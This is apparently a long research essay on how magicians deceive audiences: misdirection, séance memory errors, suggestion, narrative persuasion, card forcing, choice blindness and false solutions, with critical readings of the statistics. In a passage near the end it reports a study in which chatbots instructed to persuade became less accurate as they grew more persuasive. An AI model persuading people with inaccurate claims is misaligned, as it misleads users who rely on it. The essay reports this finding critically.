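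Covering the face made people readier to say that they had seen a toss, whether it was real or fake, but did not significantly change how well they could tell the two apart. The percentages that seem to show a visible face weakening the illusion include real tosses. Hergovich and Oberfichtner also object that the rectangle filled more than a sixth of the picture and may itself have affected what people saw. They distinguish between using gaze to suggest an event that never happened, such as a coin flying across, and using it to distract people from an event that did happen. The evidence for distraction is considerably better, since the results for suggestion, with King's coin and the vanishing ball, are mixed.

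What people know beforehand can make them notice more. Barnhart and Goldinger showed a second group of 34 people three videos in which the coin didn't move, and asked after each one where the coin was. In the fourth video the coin moved, and only six people missed it, compared with 18 of the 33 who had seen no earlier videos. Magicians would expect the opposite, because repeating an innocent action is supposed to make the audience stop watching it. Barnhart and Goldinger suggest that the task became easier with practice, which left people with attention to spare. They also consider that the cup may have become less interesting. A simpler explanation is that these people had already answered three questions about the coin's position and knew that it mattered.

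Magicians have been wrong about their own misdirection in other cases too. *Perceptual elements in Penn & Teller’s “Cups and Balls” magic trick* reports that dropping a ball distracted people less than lifting it did, contrary to the magician's intuition.

But a warning doesn't always help. Kuhn and Martinez report that telling people about the cigarette trick in advance made them more likely to catch it on video, but not when they watched it live. In *Don't be fooled!* (Kuhn, Teszka and colleagues, 2016), a magician made eye contact and asked a question while a playing card visibly changed colour. People told to keep their attention on the cards were better at keeping their eyes off his face. Yet most participants missed the change, and where they looked made no difference to whether they noticed it. People seem to have more control over their eyes than over their covert attention, so a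 spectator can watch the cards as told and still miss the change.

Attention also rises and falls over time, and magicians try to act when it is low, such as just after a joke. In *Blink and you'll miss it*, Wiseman and Nakano (2016) looked for such moments by tracking blinks, which earlier research had linked to relaxed attention. Twenty people watched a two-minute video of Teller plucking coins from the air. At 11 points, six or more of them blinked together, which is more than chance would produce. Four of Teller's seven secret actions fell close to one of these points.

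This result is promising but weak. Wiseman and Nakano chose the video hoping to find the effect, and they did not test whether people who blinked were more likely to miss anything. If six of 20 people blink, up to 14 still have their eyes open. Blinking may therefore mark moments when an audience relaxes but do little to hide the secret action. In the cigarette trick, Kuhn and Tatler had already found no support for the idea that people missed the fall because they were blinking.

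De Lucas and Duñabeitia consider attention the best-established part of research on magic. It is the subject of 17 of the 55 studies in their 2026 review, and several laboratories have found that people can look at one place while attending to another. But in quality ratings they describe as preliminary, the reviewers found substantial methodological problems in seven of the 55 studies, five of them on attention, and rated only three of the attention studies relatively good. The median study in the review had 50 participants, and 22 of the 55 came from the United Kingdom. It seems safe to conclude that people often miss visible events when something else occupies them. The exact percentages and the relative strength of different cues are much less certain.

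### Being wrong about how one noticed

People who do catch the method can be mistaken about how they did it. De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe an experiment with four tricks, some of which relied on *change blindness*, the failure to notice that something in a scene has changed. People who noticed the method believed they had looked at the critical spot more often than people who missed it. The eye tracker showed that most of them had caught it in their peripheral vision. They also thought other people would be more likely to notice the method.

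These people noticed the right thing but misunderstood why. They seem to have assumed that noticing something requires looking at it. The same assumption can mislead people who missed the method. If they were looking in roughly the right direction and saw nothing fall, they will tend to conclude that nothing fell. Kuhn and colleagues argue in their taxonomy that misdirection works especially well when it exploits such mistaken beliefs about perception. People think they take in the whole scene, but they are aware of rather little outside the focus of their attention.

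Bayes' rule shows how much it can matter when people overestimate what they would notice. Suppose a spectator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Kuhn dropped the cigarette into his lap, and assumes that anyone watching would notice a drop 95 per cent of the time. The chance of seeing nothing is then 5 per cent if Kuhn dropped it and close to 100 per cent if he did not, since nobody who watched the altered lighter video reported a fall. A spectator who saw nothing would therefore put the chance of a drop at only about 5 per cent. But 18 of Kuhn's 20 spectators missed the drop, so the chance of seeing nothing despite a drop was nearer 90 per cent. Seeing nothing should therefore lower the spectator's estimate only slightly, from 50 to about 47 per cent.

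### In what sense is missing something a contribution?

Spectators contribute to their own deception by deciding, mostly without thinking about it, what is relevant. They don't choose to miss things or make assumptions in order to be fooled. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a magician holds a coin and announces that it will vanish when he strikes it with a wand for the third time. Everyone watches the coin, and the wand vanishes. Given what the magician had told them, the audience were right to think that the coin mattered, and they were attending as well as they could.

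Assumptions about when a trick begins also make people miss things. Kuhn and colleagues describe a magician who seems to eat a lighter that has already left his hands. Few people watch for a secret action before the effect has started, because they assume the trick happens between the announcement and the surprise. They also pay less attention to an action that has an obvious purpose. Both habits are sensible, since nobody can examine everything, but they let magicians predict when a secret action is likely to go unnoticed.

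Missing the event is a form of automatic completion, but the spectator infers that nothing happened and could in principle withhold that conclusion. Abbott's guests made a similar mistake when they reasoned well from a wrong assumption about which ball they were holding.

The experiments also give some idea of how much the performer and the viewers each contribute. In the green ball videos, one person in 24 missed the visible action without misdirection, and 16 in 24 missed the same action with the strongest misdirection. Only the performer's behaviour had changed. In the coin experiment, both groups watched the same critical videos, but 55 per cent of one group and 18 per cent of the other missed the coin because they had learned to expect different things. The two effects cannot be compared directly because the tricks were different, but both are large.

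### Overlooking errors in a chatbot's answer

None of these experiments involved a chatbot, so they apply to chatbots only by analogy. Someone who scans a chatbot's answer for a museum's closing time might miss a sentence saying that the museum is shut on the day of their visit, because they are looking for something else. Someone who reads a long answer and notices nothing wrong may also conclude that nothing is wrong, just as a spectator who saw nothing fall concludes that nothing fell. That inference is probably the most useful part of the comparison, because it requires only that people overestimate how much they notice. The experiments don't show how often readers of AI answers make it.

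The analogy fails in other respects. The cigarette is in view for a fraction of a second, while a chatbot's answer stays on the screen, where the user can reread it. More importantly, anyone who attends to the falling cigarette can see it fall, but a wrong date looks just like a right one. However carefully users read, they can find the error only if they know the correct date or look it up. Accepting a false date is therefore usually a failure to check rather than inattentional blindness. A chatbot also has no equivalent of Kuhn's timing, unless something in the answer happens to draw attention away from the error.

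A fairer comparison would use errors that readers could detect from the text alone, such as a total that does not match the figures above it or two paragraphs that contradict each other. An experiment modeled on the lighter study could give some people an answer containing a contradiction and others the same answer without it, then ask everyone a question that they would answer differently only if they had noticed the contradiction. If people who missed it found it once they were told to look for one, inattention would be a good explanation. If they still could not find it, the problem would be their understanding of the text, and the comparison with magic would be of little use.

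## How do stories and retelling change what people believe?

People can also notice a secret action and then remember it wrongly. In the 1880s Richard Hodgson, who investigated spiritualist mediums, watched a juggler do a coin trick for an officer. As the officer stooped to put a coin on the ground, the juggler leaned forward, took it from his fingers and laid it beside the others. Afterwards the officer was sure he had put the coin down himself, and asked Hodgson to confirm it. The trick would have failed if the officer had put the coin down, so his mistaken memory ruled out the right explanation.

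Hodgson thought the officer had probably noticed the juggler's movement, but so faintly that the idea that he had put the coin down himself soon replaced it. Hodgson could not check this, and the officer may never have noticed the movement. The same doubt affects most research on memory for magic.

### Davey's séances

S. J. Davey, who worked with Hodgson, had once been a believer. In 1884 he attended a séance with William Eglinton, a medium who specialised in slate-writing. In slate-writing, the medium held a slate against the underside of a table, or laid two slates together with a crumb of pencil between them, and writing would appear. Davey thought only spirits could explain what he saw. He later learned to produce the writing by conjuring, and in 1886 he began giving séances of his own.

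Davey's sitters included businessmen, lawyers, teachers, electrical engineers and a professional conjurer. He often told them that spirits were not involved, but he refused to explain what he was doing and invited them to decide whether he was cheating. They wrote down what had happened as soon as they could. Hodgson attended some of the séances as an ordinary sitter, watching Davey's hands, and the two men then compared the reports with what Davey had done.

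Sitters at seances reported answers to secret questions appearing inside locked slates, writing in a colour that a sitter had only thought of, and a letter in Japanese inside a double slate that the witness had locked and sealed, but all of it was conjuring. In *Belief in the paranormal and suggestion in the seance room*, Wiseman, Greening and Smith report that many sitters left out important events or put them in the wrong order, and often believed that they had seen something paranormal.

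Hodgson distinguished four kinds of error, any of which could lead an honest sitter to claim wrongly that they had examined a slate just before the writing appeared.

| Error | What goes wrong in memory | What may really have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | An event drops out | Davey handled the slate between the examination and the writing |
| Substitution | A different version replaces the event | The sitter examined the slate less thoroughly |
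| Transposition | The event moves to another time | The sitter examined the slate at some other point in the séance |
| Interpolation | An event that never happened is added | The sitter did not examine the slate |

Hodgson made such mistakes himself. After one slate-writing séance, he spent six or seven hours on each of the next two days writing notes. At first he left out the conjurer asking him to move the hand holding the slate, and put a later event in its place.

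According to the Society for Psychical Research, the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace argued that Davey must have a medium's abilities as well as a conjurer's. Taken literally, the reports give this some support, since no trick could have produced the events they describe, but Hodgson argued that those events had not happened.

There was no film, so the comparison depends on the word of Hodgson and Davey, who both wanted to show that such testimony was unreliable. But unlike the sitters, they knew in advance which movements mattered. Even without their word, at least some of the accounts must have been wrong, because separate accounts of the same séance never agreed completely and sometimes differed on important points. Hodgson and Davey did not measure how common each error was, and they could not say how many errors came from faulty memory and how many from failing to notice.

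People at later séances made similar errors. In 1995, Richard Wiseman and colleagues used trickery to move a pair of maracas in a dark room. Afterwards, one in five participants wrongly said that someone had examined the maracas beforehand.

### "The table's lifting up now"

Davey's sitters made many of their mistakes without being told what to remember. Wiseman and colleagues tested what happens when a medium describes an event that is not taking place. They held eight séances at a convention for people interested in strange phenomena. At each, about 25 people sat in total darkness in a circle around a small table marked with luminous paint. A hidden assistant used a stick to move a maraca and a ball. An actor playing the medium then asked the group to move a handbell with their minds, and made no comment when it stayed still. Finally, he asked them to move the table and said that it was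 rising, though an infrared camera confirmed that it never moved.

Two weeks later, 110 of the 152 participants returned a questionnaire. Thirty-one per cent said the table had moved and 10 per cent said the bell had. Small lights in a dark room can seem to drift, which may explain some of the reports about the bell.

Wiseman and colleagues conclude that believers in the paranormal were more suggestible than disbelievers, but nearly as many disbelievers (33 per cent) as believers (36 per cent) said that the table had moved. The groups differed more in how many said that it had not moved (51 per cent of disbelievers and 31 per cent of believers), and believers were more often uncertain. Belief seems to have made people less willing to rule out the movement, but only slightly more likely to report it.

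A second experiment did not repeat the main result. Wiseman played the medium himself and said that a stationary bell was moving. Eleven per cent of the 100 people included in the analysis agreed, about the same as the 10 per cent who thought a tambourine had moved when he said nothing about it. But he also told them that a slate was not moving while an assistant moved it about two inches, and 86 per cent later said it had stayed still. Only 9 per cent said this of a candlestick that was moved the same distance without comment. However, the candlestick may have been easier to see, and technical problems prevented filming. Together, the two experiments show that suggestion can work in a séance, though not reliably.

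About a fifth of participants in each experiment reported unusual experiences other than seeing objects move, such as cold shivers, a flow of energy around the circle or a smell of hot plastic. Nobody had suggested these experiences to them.

### The key that kept bending

Wiseman and Emma Greening filmed a magician, presented as a psychic, who bent a key by sleight of hand and put it on a table. In one version he then said that the key was still bending. They removed this remark from the other version. In two experiments, 39 and 37 per cent of those who heard the remark reported that the key had continued to bend, compared with almost nobody in the other groups. In the second experiment, people who made this mistake were more confident than those who did not, and less likely to remember hearing the remark. They apparently remembered the claim but not where it came from. Believers in the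 paranormal were no more likely than disbelievers to make the mistake.

Wilson and French (2014), in *Magic and memory*, showed the same video to 180 people. Two-thirds of them watched it with a stooge who pretended to be another participant. The pair then discussed the video and filled in a short questionnaire together. The stooge insisted either that the key had kept bending or that it had not. The participant then answered a longer questionnaire alone.

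| What the other witness said | Participants who heard the "psychic" say the key was still bending | Participants who did not hear this |
|---|---|---|
| It did not keep bending | 7 of 30 (23%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| No discussion | 10 of 30 (33%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |
| It kept bending | 18 of 30 (60%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |

*Number who reported that the key had kept bending, from Wilson and French.*

The bottom right-hand figure is the most informative. These 30 people saw a motionless key and heard nothing about it bending while they watched, yet 12 of them later reported that it had kept bending. The stooge spoke after the video had ended, so the stooge could have changed only what they remembered or were willing to say, not what they saw.

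Wilson and French favour memory as the explanation, because people who agreed with the stooge that the key had kept bending were more confident (6.1 out of 7 on average) than those who disagreed (4.7). It is hard to be sure, because having another witness agree is a good reason to feel confident, whatever one remembers. The participants had also just answered the same question jointly with the stooge, and some may have stuck to that answer.

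Trusting another witness is usually sensible. Suppose one person's account is four times as likely if the key bent as if it didn't. Two such accounts, given independently, are together 16 times as likely. If the second person has merely adopted the first person's account, the figure is still only four. People who talk before giving evidence can therefore become more confident without having any more evidence. Hodgson had noticed something similar in reports of séances. One sitter would write the report and the others would endorse it word for word, although accounts written separately never matched.

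This time belief did make a difference, with 38 per cent of believers reporting that the key had kept bending, compared with 17 per cent of disbelievers. Wilson and French attribute the discrepancy with the earlier study to their better-tested questionnaire about belief. Belief also affected how people explained what they thought they had seen. Of those who reported the extra bending, 13 of 33 believers considered the demonstration paranormal, but only one of 16 disbelievers did. People can therefore falsely remember an impossible event without believing it was supernatural, and most of these people seem to have assumed it was a trick.

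Believers may also remember fewer of the details that would help them find a better explanation. De Lucas and Duñabeitia cite a 1995 study by Wiseman and Robert Morris in which disbelievers remembered more of the details relevant to detecting the deception.

### What people take home from a trick

The magician Joshua Jay told KQED how he uses retelling in his show. He seems to drop a coin, and it vanishes. A minute later he reminds the audience how they saw that it fell from his hand and "disintegrated in midair". He may mention it two or three more times during the show, adding that the coin turned to dust when it reached his knee. He says some people leave swearing that they saw this happen.

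The word "disintegrated" makes the trick more impressive, and it also moves the vanish away from Jay's hand, so a spectator who later tries to work out the method will think about the wrong place. Nobody seems to have measured how often this works. Jay's evidence comes from people who talk to him after shows, who are probably the ones he impressed most. The experiment with the stooge makes his claim plausible, since it also introduced the false detail after the event. The audience contributes by treating Jay's description as part of what they saw.

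Spectators continue to deceive themselves when they tell their friends about a trick. Rensink and Kuhn describe someone who remembers five lemons appearing under a cup when there were three. Their most extreme case is the Indian rope trick, in which a magician makes a rope rise into the air and an assistant climbs it. They consider it extremely unlikely that anyone ever performed the trick as witnesses describe it, and attribute the reports to false memories. Wiseman and the historian Peter Lamont compared eyewitness accounts of the trick in 1996 and found that accounts tended to be more impressive the more time had passed since the witness saw it. This fits the idea that stories improve with retelling, although people who saw something dull may also have been less likely to write about it decades later.

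### Being absorbed in a story

Teller told the podcast Discourse in Magic that misdirection is "the story you get the audience to tell itself". Psychologists have mostly studied whether stories told by someone else change what people believe about the real world.

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed that stories change beliefs through *transportation*, an absorption that takes up a person's attention, feelings and imagination. They measured it with a 15-item questionnaire on, for example, how easily readers could picture the events and whether their minds had wandered. In the main story, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Among 97 readers, those who were more absorbed held beliefs that fitted the story better, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom.

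People who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping, which would also explain this correlation. So Green and Brock tried to change how absorbed people were. In an experiment with 258 participants, they asked some readers to look for words that a fourth-grader would not know. These readers were less absorbed, and their beliefs were less in line with the story. This is better evidence that absorption matters, but people looking for difficult words may also take in less of the story.

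Absorption might persuade because absorbed readers argue less with what they read, though there are other explanations. In another of Green and Brock's experiments, 69 people marked anything in the story that seemed false, and the more absorbed readers marked fewer passages. Absorption may have made them less critical, or they may have been more absorbed because the story seemed true.

A second explanation is imagery. A reader who vividly pictured a murder in a mall may later find it easier to imagine another one, and so judge malls to be more dangerous. This would connect stories with the memory experiments, where things people only imagined or heard about also influenced them as if they had seen them.

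The third explanation is identification, in which readers take on a character's goals and point of view. Anneke de Graaf and colleagues tested this in 2012 by telling the same events from the viewpoint of one of two characters with opposing aims. Readers' attitudes moved towards those of the character whose viewpoint they read. The idea that readers argue less with a story does not explain this well on its own, because both versions described the same events. The three explanations are compatible, and a vivid story with a likeable hero probably persuades in all three ways.

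### Does disbelief take effort?

In 1817 the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge wrote that readers of poetry accept supernatural characters through a "willing suspension of disbelief for the moment". On this view, readers disbelieve by default and choose to set their disbelief aside. The psychologist Richard Gerrig argued instead, in *Experiencing Narrative Worlds* (1993), that people accept what they read in the course of understanding it and have to do extra work to reject it. On his account, they would often lack the knowledge or motivation to do that work.

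Deborah Prentice, Gerrig and Daniel Bailis tested this in 1997 by giving students at Yale and Princeton stories containing dubious claims about the world. Readers moved towards a story's claims when it was set at the other university, but not when it was set at their own. The familiar setting had apparently made them read more critically. When Christian Wheeler, Green and Brock repeated the experiment two years later, the stories again changed beliefs, but the setting did not reliably make a difference. There is therefore good evidence that fiction can change beliefs, but weaker evidence for Gerrig's explanation of when it does.

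Green and Brock's results also favour Gerrig. Telling readers that the murder story was fiction rather than fact generally did not change how absorbed they were or what they believed afterwards. If readers disbelieved fiction by default, the label should have mattered. But learning from fiction can be reasonable, because novelists include a lot of true information, and a murder in a mall could really happen.

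Coleridge and Gerrig are partly describing different things. Someone who enjoys a poem about a ghostly ship knowingly accepts the ship for the moment but does not believe it is real. The same reader may also pick up a false belief about sailing from the poem without agreeing to it, which is closer to automatic completion.

Stories have a small effect on what people believe, on average. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard's (2016) meta-analysis of experiments on narrative persuasion found correlations between exposure to a story and agreement with it of .17 for beliefs, .19 for attitudes and .17 for intentions. The correlation for behaviour was .23, but it came from only five studies. If equal numbers of people had and had not read a story, and half of the whole group accepted its claim, a correlation of .17 would mean that 58.5 per cent of the readers accepted it, compared with 41.5 per cent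 of the others. Fuyuan Shen and colleagues (2015) found a much smaller average correlation, .063, in research on health messages. A story can evidently persuade some people, but most readers would have held the same view without it.

### When the magician's story makes no difference

Magicians also tell stories while they work, and many think this *patter* helps hide the method. A recent experiment tested this idea with Three-Card Monte, in which a performer mixes three face-down cards and the viewer tries to follow the red one. Popular Science's *All that magician chitchat?* describes three versions, in which the performer told a story about the cards, an unrelated story or no story. The red card had a visible water stain, so anyone who noticed the stain could follow the card easily. The researchers also recorded where people looked.

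The story made no reliable difference to whether people noticed the stain. The researchers compared this with the experiment on Mac King's coin toss, in which a visible face did not strengthen the illusion. According to De Lucas and Duñabeitia, speech and social cues may be redundant when the sleight of hand is good enough to work alone.

This is evidence against the idea that any story will distract an audience. It is much weaker evidence about absorption because, as the researchers acknowledge, the stories may have been too dull to absorb anyone. The viewers also had a demanding visual task, which gave them a reason to concentrate on the cards whatever the performer said. The experiment tested what people noticed during the trick, whereas Jay uses his story to change what they remember afterward. Robert Alexander, one of the researchers, suggests in NYIT's *Debunked* (2026) that patter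 may affect how people feel while they watch. If so, it could make a trick more memorable, or more worth retelling, without hiding anything.

### Stories written by AI

If readers ignore whether a story is fact or fiction, they might also ignore whether a person or a machine wrote it. In *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation*, Tanja Messingschlager and Markus Appel found that readers were less absorbed in a contemporary story when they thought an AI had written it, but the supposed author made no such difference for science fiction. Their study measured absorption, which is only one step towards changing a belief.

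Labels seem to matter less for persuasion, at least with arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. Nearly 95 per cent of those given a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. This result may not carry over to fiction, because readers can judge a policy argument on its reasons, whoever wrote it, but may care more about whether a story's author has lived through anything like it.

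Stories may not be the most persuasive thing an AI can write. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots. The researchers instructed the models to use different strategies, including storytelling, and the most effective instruction was to provide as many facts and as much evidence as possible. These short political conversations were unlike the absorbing fiction that Green and Brock had in mind, and unlike the long exchanges in which a user and a chatbot build a fiction together. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so users who responded to the apparent evidence were often relying on claims they had not checked.

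## Why do people trust what they seem to have chosen or worked out themselves?

People also contribute to their own deception through the choices they make and the explanations they come up with. They have reason to trust both because, as far as they can tell, nobody else was involved. Magicians exploit this trust by secretly controlling which card a spectator picks and by encouraging wrong ideas about how a trick works.

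### Two ways to force a card

In *The Magician's Choice*, Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn distinguish *decision forces*, in which the magician influences what a person chooses, from *outcome forces*, in which the person chooses freely but the choice does not affect the result.

The visual riffle force is a decision force. The magician flips through a deck in front of the spectator and asks them to pick a card they see. One card stays in view slightly longer than the others, so the spectator will probably pick it. Decision forces can fail, so magicians who use them need another way to finish the trick.

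Equivoque, also called the magician's choice, is an outcome force. Suppose four cards lie face down in a row, and the magician wants the spectator to end up with the third. He asks the spectator to touch two cards. If the third card is one of them, he takes away the other two. If it isn't, he takes away the two the spectator touched. He then asks the spectator to touch one of the two remaining cards. If the spectator touches the third card, he removes the other, and if not, he removes the card they touched. Either way, only the third card remains. This works because "touch", unlike "choose", doesn't settle whether the card stays or goes.

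In the riffle force, the spectator chooses a card without noticing that the magician has influenced the choice. In equivoque, the spectator chooses freely but wrongly believes that the choice affects the outcome.

### How free a forced choice feels

In *Influencing choice without awareness*, Olson, Amlani and colleagues (2015) tried the riffle force on people they met on campuses and streets in Vancouver. The magician flipped through the deck in about half a second, and 103 of 105 people took the card he wanted. Of those 103, 91 per cent said they had chosen freely.

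Olson and colleagues asked 61 of the participants why they had chosen the forced card. Thirty-two had no reason, 11 said it was the only card they had seen clearly, and eight said it stood out. The other ten gave reasons that had nothing to do with the force. Eight of these said the card had a bright colour, and some said so even when it was black. Olson and colleagues conclude that many people invented an explanation, but these ten were only 16 per cent of those asked, and nearly twice as many, 19, gave reasons close to the truth.

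The force was much weaker on a computer. When students watched 26 cards flash past, they picked the one shown longest 30 per cent of the time, still about eight times the rate expected by chance. The live performance may have put more pressure on people, or the timing on the computer may have been wrong.

Other experiments have tested different forces. *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?* (Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues, 2013) tested the riffle force and the classic force, in which the magician times his movements so that the intended card meets the spectator's fingers. In *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) laid four cards face down and asked people to push one forward, expecting most to push the third from the left, which is the easiest to reach with the right hand. *Influencing choices with conversational primes*, also by Pailhès and Kuhn,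 tested a force created by the British illusionist Derren Brown, in which the performer makes gestures that suggest a diamond shape and the number three while asking people to think of a card.

| Force | Took the intended card | Expected by chance | How free the choice felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riffle (105 people) | 98% | 2% | 91% of those who took the card said they had chosen freely |
| Riffle (31 people) | 45% | 2% | About the same whether or not the force worked |
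| Classic (31 people) | 55% | 2% | About the same whether or not the force worked |
| Position (200 people) | 52% | 25% | About the same for the intended card and the others |
| Gestures and words (90 people) | 18% | 2% | 84 out of 100, compared with 80 for other cards |
| Equivoque (97 people) | 100% | 25% | 80 out of 100 for touching the cards |

*Results of live or filmed performances, from Olson and colleagues, Shalom and colleagues, Pailhès and Kuhn, Pailhès and Kuhn and Pailhès and colleagues.*

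In the four experiments that compared the two groups, people who took the card the magician intended felt about as free as people who took another card. Feeling free therefore gives people almost no evidence about whether the magician influenced them.

People feel that an influenced choice was free only when the influence is subtle. When Shalom and colleagues showed people videos of a deck of cards being riffled, people chose cards visible for 120 to 200 milliseconds more often than briefer ones, without feeling any less free. They chose cards visible for longer even more often, but then reported that the magician had forced their choice.

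The evidence for the gesture force is weaker than for the others. Sixteen of 90 people thought of the three of diamonds, compared with none of 23 who watched the same performer without the gestures. But 23 is a small group, and even if one person in 20 normally named that card, there would be a 31 per cent chance that none of the 23 did. However, Pailhès and Kuhn report a separate study of 240 people in which 15 per cent named it, so the force probably has some effect. Only three of the 16 said they knew why they had thought of the card. One person who chose a three explained, "I always seem to count in 3s, and diamond because I hate jewellery."

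A small change in wording can make people less predictable. In the second position experiment, 60 per cent of those asked to "push a card" pushed the third one, but only 36 per cent did when asked to "choose a card, and then push it". This fits the advice in *On the cognitive bases of illusionism* that magicians should get quick, automatic answers from spectators. But pushing the nearest card is hardly irrational, because the backs are identical and people have no reason to prefer another.

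The rating of 80 for equivoque doesn't show an illusion, because people really could touch any cards they liked. A better measure is how much impact they thought they had on which card they ended up with. On average they said 53 out of 100, when the right answer was zero. Nobody in that experiment said they had understood the trick, and in another, seeing it three times did not significantly reduce the rating.

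Pailhès and colleagues then used four holiday destinations instead of cards. They told half the participants that they would get Paris before asking them to touch some destinations. These participants still rated their impact on the outcome at 44, compared with 62 for those who experienced equivoque. Much of the rating therefore seems to come from how people understand the question or use the scale, with equivoque adding about 18 points.

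### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found that people will sometimes defend a choice they never made. They showed participants two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch in only about a quarter of these trials. In the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

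People may still have some idea why they choose things. Someone holding the wrong photograph may accurately describe what they like about that face and be mistaken only about which face they picked. The detection rate also depends on what people are willing to say, and some may suspect a switch without mentioning it. In a later experiment on political opinions, Andrés Rieznik and colleagues (2017) found that people were less confident in answers the experimenters had switched, even when they did not report noticing anything, so they may have sensed that something was wrong.

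Being misled about a choice can also affect later ones. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed people the same pairs of faces again. When the experimenter had led people to believe they had chosen a face they had actually rejected, they were more likely to choose that face the next time and rated it as more attractive. Because these people had initially preferred the other face, the result is much less open to a common objection to research on choice and preference, that choosing something may only reveal that a person liked it already.

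Pailhès and colleagues expected equivoque to have the same effect, but it did not make people like Paris significantly more. One possible reason is that Johansson and colleagues asked people to justify their supposed choice, whereas nobody had to justify choosing Paris. If so, giving reasons for a choice may matter more than believing one made it.

### Explanations that get in the way

People often have good reason to trust an explanation they find themselves. De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe an experiment in which people watched magic tricks repeatedly and tried to work out the method. Solutions that came as a sudden insight were correct more often than those reached step by step, and people were more confident in them. But confidence is not always a good guide. In another experiment, children and adults tried to explain a vanishing trick. Explanations became more plausible as children got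 older, but confidence fell during childhood and rose again in adulthood, so both younger children and older adults were relatively overconfident in wrong explanations.

A *false solution* is a wrong explanation of a trick that keeps a spectator from finding the right one. The Spanish magician Juan Tamariz made false solutions part of a general approach to designing tricks. He advises magicians to anticipate the explanations spectators will think of, including wrong ones, and to rule them out during the performance. After rejecting several explanations, a spectator may feel that none is left. Abbott's heavy duplicate ball was more direct, since it led his guests to reject the correct explanation.

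Cyril Thomas and André Didierjean tested the effect of a false solution using a card trick with a simple secret, that all the cards were identical. Hearing an unlikely explanation once was enough to prevent people from finding the real one. Even after the researchers ruled out the false explanation and invited people to look for another, 80 per cent failed and assumed that the trick had no simpler solution.

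Ruling out one explanation should make the others more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a spectator gives the false explanation a probability of 60 per cent, identical cards 10 per cent, and everything else 30 per cent. Ruling out the false explanation should then raise the probability of identical cards to 10 out of the remaining 40, or 25 per cent. But this happens only if the spectator has thought of identical cards. Someone who hasn't may conclude that the trick is inexplicable, when they have ruled out only the explanations they thought of.

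The 80 per cent figure shows that withdrawing a bad explanation often isn't enough. It does not show how much difference the false solution made, because some people would have missed the answer anyway. In a related experiment, people were more likely to get stuck after researchers offered them two implausible explanations and told them both were wrong. Hints about the real method could then help them, so people who cannot explain a trick may need a new idea more than another warning about the old one.

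### Does taking part make a trick stronger?

Magicians widely believe that tricks are more powerful when the audience takes part. Wincza and Kuhn (2025) tested this in *Challenging Magicians’ Intuitive Insights* with 134 people, mostly students, who watched two card tricks in small groups. One person in each group chose the card while the others watched. Afterwards, everyone rated how much they enjoyed each trick, how confused they were, and how strongly they felt various other emotions.

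In the first trick, those who chose the card were slightly more anxious than the onlookers, but no more engaged or confused. In the second, they were clearly more confused and possibly more engaged. Enjoyment did not differ significantly in either trick, so the statistics support neither a University of Plymouth press release, which says that participants enjoyed the trick less, nor the paper's own discussion, which says that taking part can increase enjoyment. The greater confusion needs replicating, because Wincza and Kuhn report 48 comparisons without correcting for their number, and two or three would probably be significant by chance.

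Wincza and Kuhn also asked 201 magicians whether magic is more impressive in the spectator's hand than elsewhere. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), their answers averaged 1.45. But in the second trick, where a card changed into another one either between a spectator's hands or under a card box, people found the change equally impossible in both places.

In Wincza and Kuhn's first trick, people rated the choice of card as freer when someone picked it from the deck (91 out of 100) than when someone named it (78). They also thought the magician was more likely to have influenced a named card. Magicians in an earlier survey had expected naming a card to feel freer, which seems reasonable because it is harder to influence what someone names.

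Wincza and Kuhn suggest that people feel more in control of their actions than of their thoughts. This can't be the whole explanation, because onlookers, who had neither picked nor named a card, gave much the same ratings. People who picked a card had also seen that the cards were all different and had shuffled them, so they may have had better evidence that the choice was fair. In the live show by Shalom and colleagues, which included a very similar trick with a named card, naming felt about as free as picking, but only 31 people took part.

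These results are evidence against the idea that taking part reliably makes magic more enjoyable. We can learn much less from them about deception, because Wincza and Kuhn did not measure whether participants were more likely than onlookers to believe something false about the method. Joshua Jay could still be right that people trust a deck more after handling it.

### Do magicians have special psychological insight?

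Some researchers have argued that magicians understand the mind in ways that psychologists are only beginning to discover, and there is some evidence for this. Ninety-one magicians estimated on average that 57 per cent of people would take the third of four cards, and 52 per cent did. By 1905, magicians had also described a trick that relies on change blindness, about nine decades before vision researchers reported the effect.

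Magicians have also been wrong about what makes their tricks work. In the criss-cross force, the spectator cuts the deck and the magician lays the bottom half across the top half. After a pause, the spectator takes what seems to be the card at the cut, but is really the original top card. Magicians thought the pause was the most important part of the trick, but experiments showed that it made no difference. Cole and Millett tested another of Derren Brown's ideas, that slipping the syllable "king" into the instruction to pick a card will make people choose a king, and found that it did not.

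One explanation is that magicians see which card people take, so they can learn how often a force works, but they rarely find out how free the choice felt. They also seldom perform a trick with and without one detail to see whether that detail matters. A magician can therefore be very good at fooling people while being wrong about why the method works.

Cole and Millett give two further reasons for caution. Because people generally overestimate how much they control events, magicians may mistakenly believe that a technique works. They may also mislead researchers deliberately, for example by claiming to use subliminal suggestion when the trick depends on a hidden compartment. A false psychological explanation can be part of an entertainer's act, and it may also work as a false solution.

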